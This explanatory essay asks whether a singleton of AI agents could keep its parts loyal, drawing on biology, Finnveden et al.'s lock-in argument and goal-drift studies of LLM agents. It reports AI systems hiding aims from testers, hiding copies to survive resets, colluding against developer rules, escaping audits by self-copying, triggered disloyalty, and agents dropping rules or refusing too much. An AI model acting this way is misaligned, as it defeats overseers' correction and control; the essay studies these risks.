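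Fear of the technology could be a better basis. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave speeches that Bengio considered very similar to his own. A coalition against a common danger would defeat its purpose by leaving out a rival. But Bengio told the Council that the same companies say they are locked in a race, and shared fear has not yet made any of them leave it.

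### Could the winner discard what the race favoured?

A short race allows less selection. In the example of the complaint-answering assistants, the faster-spreading version would grow from 1 per cent of the market to just under 3 per cent in one year, but to 65 per cent in five. Staff and company cultures would change little in a race that lasted a year or two. AI designs could change much more, because systems that help build their successors may go through many generations in that time.

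A winner that needs allies also can't impose whatever goals it likes. Assadi counts a compromise among the dominant actors as a chosen future, provided they would have accepted it before the competition began to change the world, even if it fully satisfies none of them. Such bargaining would dilute any one member's odd or extreme aims, but it protects only those whose help the coalition needs. If three blocs hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's power and any two can defeat the third, the terms need to satisfy only two of them.

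The most hopeful possibility is that the winner stops to decide what kind of agent should govern, and discards traits that were useful only for winning. Habits such as haste and secrecy should be the easiest to drop, since the reason for them would be gone. Developers already design some traits deliberately. Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it, and in its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI threw away a trait it had produced by accident.

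But the people and AI systems making the decision would themselves be products of the race. Someone who has spent years believing that no rival can be trusted may see that belief as something learned from experience and want the singleton to keep it. An AI system that had learned to hide its aims from testers would have strong reason to keep hiding them during a redesign. If the singleton's goals turned out to be bad, nobody outside it could correct them.

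Competitors could reduce this problem by agreeing on the design process before they know who will win. Suppose the winner would otherwise take 90 per cent of the benefits and leave the loser 10. A company with an even chance of winning would get 50 per cent on average, so an equal split gives it the same average without the risk. Once its chance rises to 80 per cent, its average rises to 74 per cent and it has a reason to refuse. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach early, while the race is still close. The winner would also have to keep its promise after the loser had lost the power to enforce it, so the agreement would need to bind the winner's staff and AI systems from the start.

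## How do living things suppress competition among their own parts?

A singleton that starts with good values could still lose them through competition among its own parts. It may contain billions of agents that copy themselves, and the kinds that copy themselves fastest will spread even if the singleton has no outside competitors. Living bodies face the same problem. Every animal consists of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone and competed with one another, yet most of these cells work for the body. Biology therefore offers the best evidence on whether a whole can restrain its parts.

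### Competitors that became parts

Biologists call it a major transition when individuals that once lived independently form a larger individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) gives three standard examples. One microbe engulfed another, and together they became the complex cell. Complex cells formed many-celled bodies. Some insects formed colonies in which workers raise a queen's young instead of their own. Once a transition is complete, the parts can replicate only as part of the whole, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026).

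A singleton made up of copies of one mind, like Shulman's superorganisms, would resemble a body or an insect colony, whose parts are related to each other. Millidge's merger of separate minds would resemble the merger of the two microbes, which were unrelated.

Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) report in *Multicellularity in animals* that multicellular life has arisen independently at least 25 times. In most of these groups, each cell can still leave and reproduce alone. *Cancer across the tree of life* reports at least seven origins of complex multicellularity, so loose groups of cells evidently form much more easily than complex bodies.

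### Selfishness and relatedness

Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, models a group whose members share a resource. Let I be how hard one member competes for its share, and G the average for its group, both between 0 and 1. The member's payoff is

W = (I/G)(1 − G)

The first factor is a member's share of the resource, and the second is how much of the resource survives. Members are therefore in the same position as the herders on Hardin's shared pasture.

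The outcome depends on r, the correlation between a member's behaviour and its group's, which in biology usually comes from relatedness. When a member competes slightly harder, its group on average does so by r times as much. At a general level of selfishness z, the member's share then grows in proportion to (1 − r)/z, and the resource shrinks in proportion to r/(1 − z). Nobody gains by changing when these are equal, which happens at

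z = 1 − r

Unrelated individuals (relatedness r = 0) use up the whole resource, full siblings in a large group (r = 0.5) preserve half of it, and clones (r = 1) preserve all of it. The worms that infect fig wasps fit this pattern, harming their hosts more where unrelated lineages mix more often.

### Starting again from one cell

Most animals keep r close to 1 by growing from a single cell. Say 1 per cent of an animal's cells carry a mutation that makes them divide at the body's expense. If the animal reproduces by splitting off a piece of 1,000 cells, the piece will contain about ten mutants, which will keep competing with the other cells. If each offspring grows from one cell instead, 99 in 100 will contain no mutants and 1 in 100 will consist entirely of mutants. An all-mutant offspring will probably die, and its copies of the mutation will be lost.

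Slime moulds show that cells can compete even when their relatedness, r, is only slightly below 1. The cells live separately, then gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die without reproducing. In the wild, r averages 0.98 within a group, yet some lineages still get more than their share of cells into the spores. Howe and colleagues doubt that slime moulds can suppress this conflict well enough to become permanently multicellular.

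Many animals also separate their reproductive cells from the rest early in life. A mutation in a skin cell then cannot pass to the next generation, however fast that cell divides. Cancers evolve inside a patient, but each one starts from scratch and dies with its host. The exceptions are a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that spread from one animal to another, and the dog cancers have evolved ways of avoiding their hosts' defences.

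Some flatworms manage without either safeguard. Laboratory strains that reproduce only by splitting have lasted for decades and seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. This is encouraging for a singleton, which might continue indefinitely without anything like a restart from one cell. But flatworms that reproduce this way carry more varied mitochondrial DNA (the small genome inside the cell's energy suppliers), so selection within the worm has more variation to act on.

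### Taking away the reward

A group whose members are not closely related can still cooperate if they gain nothing by competing with one another. Biologists call any mechanism that removes this gain "policing" and the members it restrains "cheats."

An animal usually has two copies of each chromosome, and each sperm or egg receives one of them at random. Because both copies have equal odds, a gene normally spreads only by making its body more successful. Segregation Distorter, a group of genes in fruit flies, breaks this rule by killing sperm that carry the rival copy. It can reach all of a male's offspring instead of half, yet fewer than 10 per cent of the copies of that chromosome carry it in each wild population.

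Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a genetic element in fruit flies that kills sperm that lack it. They tested 88 vulnerable strains from North Carolina and found that 74 carried genes that suppress the Distorter. Males with one strong suppressor had 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for males without it. A gene on another chromosome reaches half of a male's offspring either way, so it benefits when all his sperm survive. The Distorter reached all of the 104 offspring and would have reached roughly 55 per cent of the 225, or 124. Killing sperm therefore eliminated the Distorter's competitor but didn't give the Distorter more offspring in this experiment.

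Suppression seldom ends the conflict. Cheating genes evolve ways around suppressors, as *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* describes, and new suppressors then evolve. Some cheating genes have apparently persisted for hundreds of thousands of years without spreading to the whole population, according to *Ancient gene drives*.

In honeybees the workers do the policing. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She shares more genes with her own sons (relatedness 0.5) than with the queen's sons, her brothers (0.25). Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If there were n unrelated males, it averages

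1/8 + 1/(4n)

If a queen mates with one male, her workers' average relatedness to their sisters' sons is 0.375. Their relatedness to their brothers is 0.25, so a worker should prefer nephews to brothers. With two males, the average relatedness to nephews drops to 0.25, and with ten it drops to 0.15. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker does better if her sisters' male eggs die and the queen's survive. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) and found that workers strongly discriminate against worker-laid male eggs.

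Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify the mothers of 1,950 eggs. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays male eggs, or three or four bees in a full-sized colony, but together they lay about 7 per cent of the colony's male eggs (4 to 14 per cent would fit the data). At the removal rate Visscher measured, half of the workers' eggs are gone within 27 minutes, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Cooperation in the hive depends on continual enforcement, even though very few workers lay eggs.

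This policing is also fairly accurate. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that workers kill about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs. Over two days, they wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from cells meant for males and 4.1 per cent from cells meant for workers, and the queen soon replaced most of them. *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, compared the honeybee with ten species of wasp and found that a smaller proportion of workers lay eggs where policing is more effective. This suggests that policing discourages workers from laying eggs as well as removing the eggs they lay.

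It is less clear why workers police each other. Each worker can benefit by favoring her closer relatives, but policing may also have evolved because it makes the whole colony more productive, a possibility that *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* says researchers long neglected. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) finds that the argument from relatedness is not robust when policing changes a colony's efficiency even slightly. The reason for policing matters for a singleton because a singleton would have no rivals. Bees that police to favor their own relatives could keep doing so if theirs were the only colony in the world, but if policing exists because well-policed colonies outcompete others, selection would no longer maintain it once only one colony remained.

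### What happens when the police leave

Frank adds policing to the model by letting members pay to have a fraction a of the resource divided equally, whatever anyone does. Selfishness then settles at

z = (1 − r)/(1 − a(1 − r))

which is higher than before. Policing makes selfish behaviour less damaging, so selection does less to hold it back.

Siblings have r = 0.5. If their similarity in how much they police is also 0.5, and each unit of policing reduces a member's payoff by 40 per cent, policing settles at a = 0.5. Selfishness rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but members can act on only half of it, so two-thirds of the resource survives instead of half. With the reduction from policing included, each member's payoff is 0.53, compared with 0.50 without policing.

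If the policing then stops, the members act on their full selfishness of 0.67 and only a third of the resource survives. The group is worse off than if it had never had policing. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. A singleton that had restrained its members for a long time could be vulnerable in the same way, because selfish tendencies would have built up unnoticed while they did no harm.

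Similarly, when researchers removed the dominant males from a captive colony of pigtailed macaques, the remaining monkeys fought and bit more, and groomed and played less. The males were kept behind a wall, where the others could see them but they couldn't intervene. These males normally break up fights, usually without taking sides, though they had rarely needed to step in before the experiment. In the model, too, the strongest members do nearly all the policing, and a small advantage in resources can be enough to put them in control.

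### Bigger bodies need better defences

A person has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives 30 times as long, but people don't have a hugely higher risk of cancer, as Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) explain in *Peto's Paradox*. If a mouse had a 10 per cent chance of cancer, an animal with 1,000 times as many equally risky cells would have almost no chance of escaping it (0.9¹⁰⁰⁰). Each cell would have to be about 1,000 times safer to keep the larger animal's risk at 10 per cent, even before allowing for its longer life.

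Researchers still dispute whether larger species get more cancer. Within a species, larger individuals do get more, as expected. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that taller people have more cancer than shorter ones. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) finds that larger species have more cancer too, but that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they got bigger. According to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, these defences use energy that the body could use for other things.

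A singleton that grew from a million agents to a billion would likewise need each agent to be about 1,000 times less likely to start a successful rebellion, to keep its total risk the same. Animals evolved better defences over many generations, as those with weaker defences died younger. A singleton would have to improve its own defences as it grew.

A singleton couldn't solve the problem by encouraging healthy competition among its agents, either. Competition between cells can remove damaged ones, but it can also favour cells that multiply without performing their functions, as *How and why does aging occur?* describes.

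### A population of one

The Price equation, which splits change in a trait into selection and changes between parent and offspring, can also separate two levels of selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the version for groups. In the notation used earlier, with f now measured relative to the whole population's average, it is

change in average z from selection = Cov(F, Z) + average of Cov(f, z) within each group

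F is a group's average fitness, and Z is its average trait value. The first term measures how much groups with more of the trait outgrow other groups, and the second measures how much members with the trait outgrow others in their group.

The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, suppose one group of 100 has 10 cheats and another group of 100 has 90. Cheats harm everybody in their group, so each cooperator leaves 2 − p offspring, where p is the group's share of cheats, and each cheat leaves 5 per cent more. The first group grows to 191 and the second to 115. The cheats' share rises by about 0.4 percentage points inside each group, but falls from 50 to 40.5 per cent in the whole population because the group with few cheats grew more. Selection between groups accounts for −9.9 points of this change and selection within them for +0.4.

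A singleton has only one group, so F and Z each have a single value and can't vary together. The first term is therefore zero, and only internal selection remains. Cheats are no longer at a disadvantage for harming their group, because there is no better-run group to overtake it.

If cheats start at 1 per cent and grow 5 per cent faster per generation than everyone else, their ratio to cooperators after 200 generations is

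(1/99) × 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 175

which gives them 99.4 per cent of the population. They reach half after about 95 generations. Policing that removes a fixed share of the cheats' offspring changes the result dramatically:

| Cheats' offspring removed per generation | Cheats after 200 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 4% | 4.7% |
| 4.8% | 1% |
| 6% | 0.07% |

Removing a small share of the cheats is enough, as with retraining rule-benders, but only if it cancels the cheats' whole advantage. Gardner stresses that the Price equation makes no predictions on its own. The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, and a singleton in which cheating brought no advantage would need no policing.

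Experiments on worms directly test what happens when competition between whole organisms weakens. Some mitochondrial DNA in the worm *Caenorhabditis briggsae* has lost a section and spreads even though it harms the worm. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies*, kept populations of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 worms for up to 50 generations. The selfish DNA proliferated in small populations but not in large ones. When a single worm founds every generation, a worm weakened by selfish DNA does not have to compete with healthier worms. *Friend turned foe* describes a new mutation of this kind in a related species, which spread although it slowed the worms' development and made them less productive.

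High relatedness doesn't fully protect a whole from this effect. In another version of Frank's model, a fraction s of competition takes place inside the group, and the level of cooperation is

r(1 − s)/(1 − rs)

When relatedness (r) is 0.99, the level of cooperation is 0.99 if all competition is between groups, 0.50 if 99 per cent of competition is within groups, and zero if all competition is within groups. An experiment with bacteria that release a shared iron-gathering molecule supported the general pattern. The bacteria produced more of the molecule when they were more closely related and when groups competed with one another. Near-identical AI copies might therefore cooperate well when their group has rivals, but much less well if it is the only group.

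### Why a singleton is not a body

Policing sometimes fails in individual animals, but it persists in the population because animals that lose it leave fewer descendants. If it fails in one animal in 1,000 each generation, and those animals leave no offspring, the share without it will stay at about one in 1,000 indefinitely. A lone entity with the same failure rate and no way to repair itself has a 37 per cent chance that its policing still works after 1,000 generations, and less than a 1 per cent chance after 5,000.

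The record of life on Earth also makes policing look more reliable than it is. Bourke points out that lineages overwhelmed by internal conflict went extinct, so nobody can observe them today. The surviving animals show that a whole can control its parts for hundreds of millions of years, but we can't tell from them how many attempts failed first, and a singleton might get only one attempt.

Cheats might also be more dangerous in a singleton than in a body, because they could plan and might have longer to adapt. Most tumours die with their host, but the cancers that pass from dog to dog outlive theirs. In a singleton that never died, a lineage of disloyal agents could similarly persist and keep whatever it learned about avoiding detection.

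But a singleton could also plan, which is its main advantage over anything evolution has produced. Natural selection can't prepare for a danger that has not yet arisen, and it repairs a broken defence only if a useful mutation happens to appear. A singleton could test its policing against imagined attacks, keep defences it had not needed for centuries, and look for failures before they did damage. Digital error correction and loyalty checks might make its parts much easier to inspect than cells.

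Repairing the policing greatly improves the odds in the example. If policing breaks once in 1,000 generations on average and takes ten generations to fix, it works 99 per cent of the time. In that time, cheats with a 5 per cent advantage grow from 1 per cent of the population to only 1.6 per cent. If the repair takes 100 generations, they reach 57 per cent, and by then they may control the agents responsible for the repair. For software that copies itself daily, 100 generations is a little over three months.

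A singleton could also restore competition between groups at a lower level. It might divide its agents into thousands of separate teams, start each team from one carefully checked copy, and replace the teams that performed worst as a whole. Farming ants do something similar with the fungus they eat. They keep different strains apart, which keeps the strains from wasting effort competing, and a young queen takes her home colony's strain with her when she founds a new nest. The ants have farmed for about 50 million years, but their colonies have competed throughout that time, so a colony that managed its fungus badly could lose to one that managed it well. A singleton that chose the wrong teams would have no competitor to replace it.

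## Could a singleton made of AI systems keep its own parts loyal?

Unlike any animal, a singleton made of software could keep an exact record of its original goals and check its parts against that record. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman build the strongest case for lasting stability on this idea. They argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that determined people could do this, and leave open whether anyone will.

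### Storing a goal without errors

Writing preserves a rule but not the judgement behind it. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, either copies of human ones or AI systems that had spent years learning what the founders meant. When a hard case came up, it could start a stored mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling.

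Regular majority votes among copies can correct the bits that hardware occasionally flips, and they work far better with more than three copies. Suppose there are n copies, where n is odd, and each copy of a bit has a small chance p of flipping between checks. The chance that most copies of that bit are wrong is then about

C(n, (n+1)/2) × p^((n+1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. Adding two copies multiplies this chance by less than 4p, so errors fall exponentially as copies increase. Suppose a mind takes up a quadrillion bits, a machine checks them all once a day, and p is one in a million. The expected number of wrong bits is then:

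| Copies | After a million years | After a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 million | 3.7 trillion |
| 7 | 13 | 13 million |
| 9 | 0.00005 | 46 |
| 11 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0002 |

Nine copies are enough for a million years, and eleven are enough for a trillion. Error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

Calculations need protection too, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A singleton could run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. With these repetitions, a calculation of w steps takes roughly w log w steps in total. If the calculation grows from a trillion steps to a quintillion, each step needs only about 50 per cent more repetitions.

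All this assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the copies have to be kept far apart. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They expect AI systems to do better, because large asteroids and eruptions would threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power.

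### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes that have brought down or transformed governments, and suggest how a future institution might remove each one:

- Foreign countries intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also undermine a regime by example, as when Soviet party members saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to deal with.
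- Leaders age and die, and their successors have different views. AI systems need not age, and killing one copy achieves little if there are others.
- New technologies favour new values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This would end once people had invented every major technology. Even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to let a powerless group overtake a dominant one.
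- People inside the country rebel. Sometimes the army joins the rebels or stands aside, which AI soldiers loyal to the institution wouldn't do. Rebels without such help would face overwhelming force.

It is unclear how much difference an end to ageing would make. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most of the added stability would have to come from loyal AI staff. Formation Research, a group that studies how bad regimes could become permanent, accepts the argument about error correction and contrasts digital rulers with those of North Korea, where each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and competence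 despite the regime's efforts to stay the same.

The argument assumes that people have solved the alignment problem, meaning that they can build AGI that reliably pursues the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world. It would need only human-level systems, and it could spend heavily on inspecting them because it could stop anyone from using a cheaper, unsafe alternative. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself.

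On these assumptions, they are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so without any economic or technological progress. They see at least a 20 per cent chance that a trillion-year society is feasible and, setting aside the risk of meeting aliens, think it more likely than not. They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure that AI staff would stay loyal.

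### Checking for changed goals

Error correction doesn't stop a program that learns from changing its own aims. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ideas that experience keeps altering, and AI systems may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Return systems often to an earlier state that the institution has tested thoroughly.
- Bring important questions to fresh copies of the original system, give each copy the evidence in a different order, and take a majority vote.
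- Have copies with less exposure to new ideas supervise the ones that do the work, and block anything dangerous.
- Place systems in simulated crises where they could betray the institution, and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging by altered values, the chance that at least six do is about 0.03 per cent. But if one new situation in a hundred misleads every copy in the same way, the vote will be wrong in at least 1 per cent of new situations, however many copies take part.

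Simulated tests could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factorised. The institution could supervise a system whenever such an input appeared, or look inside it beforehand for the plan. The second option depends on how well anyone can interpret future AI systems, which Finnveden and colleagues consider quite uncertain.

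Even perfectly copied systems would come to differ through their jobs and experiences, and one might acquire a habit that spread to others. Supervisors would have to look for habits that were spreading, as well as for individual systems that were disloyal.

### When the words stay the same

Suppose a singleton's founding rule requires it to subsidise minds that live worthwhile lives. A thousand years later, two minds that share half their memories apply for the subsidy. Perfect copying has preserved the rule, but the rule doesn't specify whether they count as one mind or two. The singleton can wake a stored founder to ask what the rule meant, but someone must first explain a thousand years of history, and how they explain it may determine the founder's answer.

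Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a system has drifted rather than just learned something. The first is that its aims plainly contradict the original goal. The second is that an earlier version of the system, given an accurate summary of the current version's reasoning, confidently judges that the current version has broken a rule. The third is that its conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it received the arguments.

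A veto by earlier versions could block good changes along with bad ones. A doctor from 1800 who learned that surgeons now remove and replace people's hearts might conclude that medicine had abandoned its purpose. Giving the doctor more background might change that judgment, but it would also make the doctor more like the surgeons under review.

Engineers have the same difficulty with existing agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift. Someone who sees only an agent's changed behaviour may be unable to tell whether it has properly adjusted its priorities to new intelligence or has drifted by pursuing a misreading of its orders.

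Immortality doesn't entirely solve the succession problem either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. An AI that will learn for a thousand years may become much cleverer, and it has as much reason to worry about its future self's goals as about a successor's.

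### What researchers have measured

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how well AI agents keep to their goals during long tasks. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news stories pushed the agent towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

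The drift score was how much smaller a share of the budget went to the right stocks than in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, depending on the model. When the instruction was to minimise emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift considerably.

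The researchers also had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, most a word or less). The others drifted more after longer temporary phases, mainly by failing to sell stocks they had bought earlier. They usually drifted much less when meaningless text of the same length replaced the temporary phase. This is weak evidence that the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour.

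Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it ten times per model and found almost no drift except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then gave each model a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered off course. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Several other models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the fund tests. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which emergency patients saw a doctor, most models recovered.

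A singleton that relies on resets could still face inherited drift. An agent restored to its original state has to take over its predecessor's unfinished work, and if the predecessor had drifted, the records of that work could cause the restored agent to drift too.

Values learned in training can also override a model's instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule required agents to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of keeping the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted from a rule that protected people's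 privacy. A singleton might therefore do better to train its goals into its agents than to give them a list of rules.

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because it can no longer see the rule. Agents that work for a long time run out of working memory, so the software around them replaces older material with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request to break the rule. No model broke the rule while it could see the full history. When a summary replaced that history, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of cases. In one follow-up, models given a summary without the rule broke it 60 per cent of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero.

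A singleton's founding rules could likewise be safe in an archive but missing from the notes of the agent that needed them. But this result is also the most encouraging one for Finnveden and colleagues, because repeating the exact rule after every summary stopped the violations and took up only about 47 tokens.

Unsafe behaviour that an AI system learns from experience is harder to correct than a forgotten rule. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent write down lessons from its own work over three rounds. When it could see those lessons, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although the model itself hadn't changed. Nobody had deleted a rule, so there was none to restore. Shao and colleagues also found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained themselves on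 tasks of their own making.

But drift isn't always gradual. *ContextEcho* (2026), based on 57 real programming sessions, finds that a model can depart from its usual persona by the earliest point measured and stay that way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear link to how full the model's memory was. Scheduled resets work best against slow, steady drift and would do less against sudden failures like these.

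These experiments don't show how a system would behave over a million years. Most tested written instructions in artificial settings, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Better models may well resist these particular pressures. But in most of these tests the model's stored files were identical before and after, so error correction would have detected no errors.

### Delegates with goals of their own

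A singleton has to divide its work among many agents, and Hendrycks describes how the goals of those agents can displace the goal of the whole. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture campaigned for Americans to eat more cheese, while another federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, urged them to eat less saturated fat and therefore less cheese. Company departments likewise have reasons to preserve themselves and make the rest of the firm depend on them, whatever the chief executive wants.

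Agents that all share a goal can still produce a result that none of them wants. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, neighbourhoods become highly segregated even though every resident prefers some diversity. Testing each agent's loyalty would not reveal this kind of problem, so a singleton would also have to monitor what its agents did collectively.

Long chains of delegation make this worse. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that the original task constrains each new subgoal less as the chain grows. If every step preserved 99 per cent of the original intention and nobody corrected the losses, about 90 per cent would remain after ten steps and about 37 per cent after 100. People would be too slow to check every subgoal, and an AI that checked them would need checking too.

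Resetting a part is easy only while the part can't resist. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), an entity can choose the goals of its own subsystems, but it can't simply change a subsystem's goals once another autonomous entity runs it. An agent that expects a reset might hide a copy of itself or leave instructions for its restored version to find.

Millidge calls the extreme case "mind cancer", in which some of the minds inside a larger mind begin to reproduce for themselves. In this comparison, alignment corresponds to the body's defences against tumours. Disloyal parts might also cooperate, since METR reported in August 2026 that copies of a model had acted together against their developer's rules. If copies collude, a singleton can't rely on them to supervise one another or vote independently.

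### How complete must control be?

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could leave most of life alone. It would have to stop others from acquiring enough military power to threaten it, and from escaping into space to build a rival. It might also have to suppress some ideas, but only those that could change its AI systems' goals. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a flaw might do worldwide damage in a centralised world when it would do only limited damage in a decentralised one.

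If this proved too lax, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware probably at least as powerful as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 per person in 20 years. Watching AI agents would be harder because there could be far more of them than people. A watcher also may not understand what a more capable agent is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

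Suppose a singleton runs a trillion agents of equal size, and a thousand of them start copying themselves on computers that its auditors overlook. At first they use a billionth of all computing power. If they double every month and nobody notices, they multiply by 2²⁰, or roughly a million, in 20 months. There are then about a billion of them, using a thousandth of all computing power. At the same rate, they would have half of it nine months later.

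The outcome depends on how small a discrepancy the auditors can detect. If they notice missing computing power only when it reaches a thousandth of the total, they have nine months to act before the escaped agents hold half of it. Detecting a loss of a millionth would give them 19 months, and they would face a million agents instead of a billion.

If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each month of finding and removing the whole escaped population, a single escape has only about a one in a million chance of lasting 20 months. But with one escape a year for a million years, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 61 per cent. This is probably too pessimistic, because a larger population is easier to find and the singleton could improve its inspections after each escape. A population with a thousandth of all computing power would also not yet have defeated the singleton. Still,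 inspections that seem excellent over a century may not be good enough for the periods that Finnveden and colleagues consider.

### Freezing the system or letting it learn

The surest way to prevent drift is to stop the agents from learning. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of drifting. If the singleton resets its agents every day, at most about 0.1 per cent have drifted at any time. If it resets them once a year, an average of about 16 per cent have drifted. But an agent that is reset every day can't do a job that takes a week to learn, and, like Shulman's inspection teams, it can't learn from past attempts to deceive it.

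Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some agents learn while others, which have seen less of the same material, approve their work. A researcher might spend months on a design and then have to convince a copy of itself that had spent only a day on it. This would slow research, and the copy might reject good ideas it didn't understand.

Training agents to be more careful has a similar drawback. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents through up to 800 steps of learning from experience and found that they became less safe even when the experience was harmless. Adding examples of refusals made them safer but also made them refuse too many legitimate requests.

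A cautious enough institution could ban the study of any philosophical idea that might change its values, or halt technological progress so that new dilemmas never arose. Such a world could last for millions of years, but it might not develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. It would also keep any mistakes its founders made. Formation Research wants ways to break such stability, such as adding random noise to a ruling AI or building in regular restarts, but concedes that these would not work on a system that could redesign itself.

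Finnveden and colleagues also describe an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its values could then improve without being open to every accident or rebellion. But it would have to set the voting rules carefully, because if each copy of an agent had a vote, the agents that copied themselves fastest would win the elections.

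## What happens if a singleton goes wrong and has no rivals?

A singleton whose parts all stay loyal will carry out its mistakes as faithfully as its good decisions. This is the main objection Bostrom raises to his own idea. States also go bad, but their neighbours limit the damage. Rivals may overtake a badly run state or intervene in it, some of its people may leave, and inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it. A more successful neighbour can also inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so its inhabitants could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it. The paper also argues that voters, who often know little about national politics, would do worse at judging a government of the whole world.

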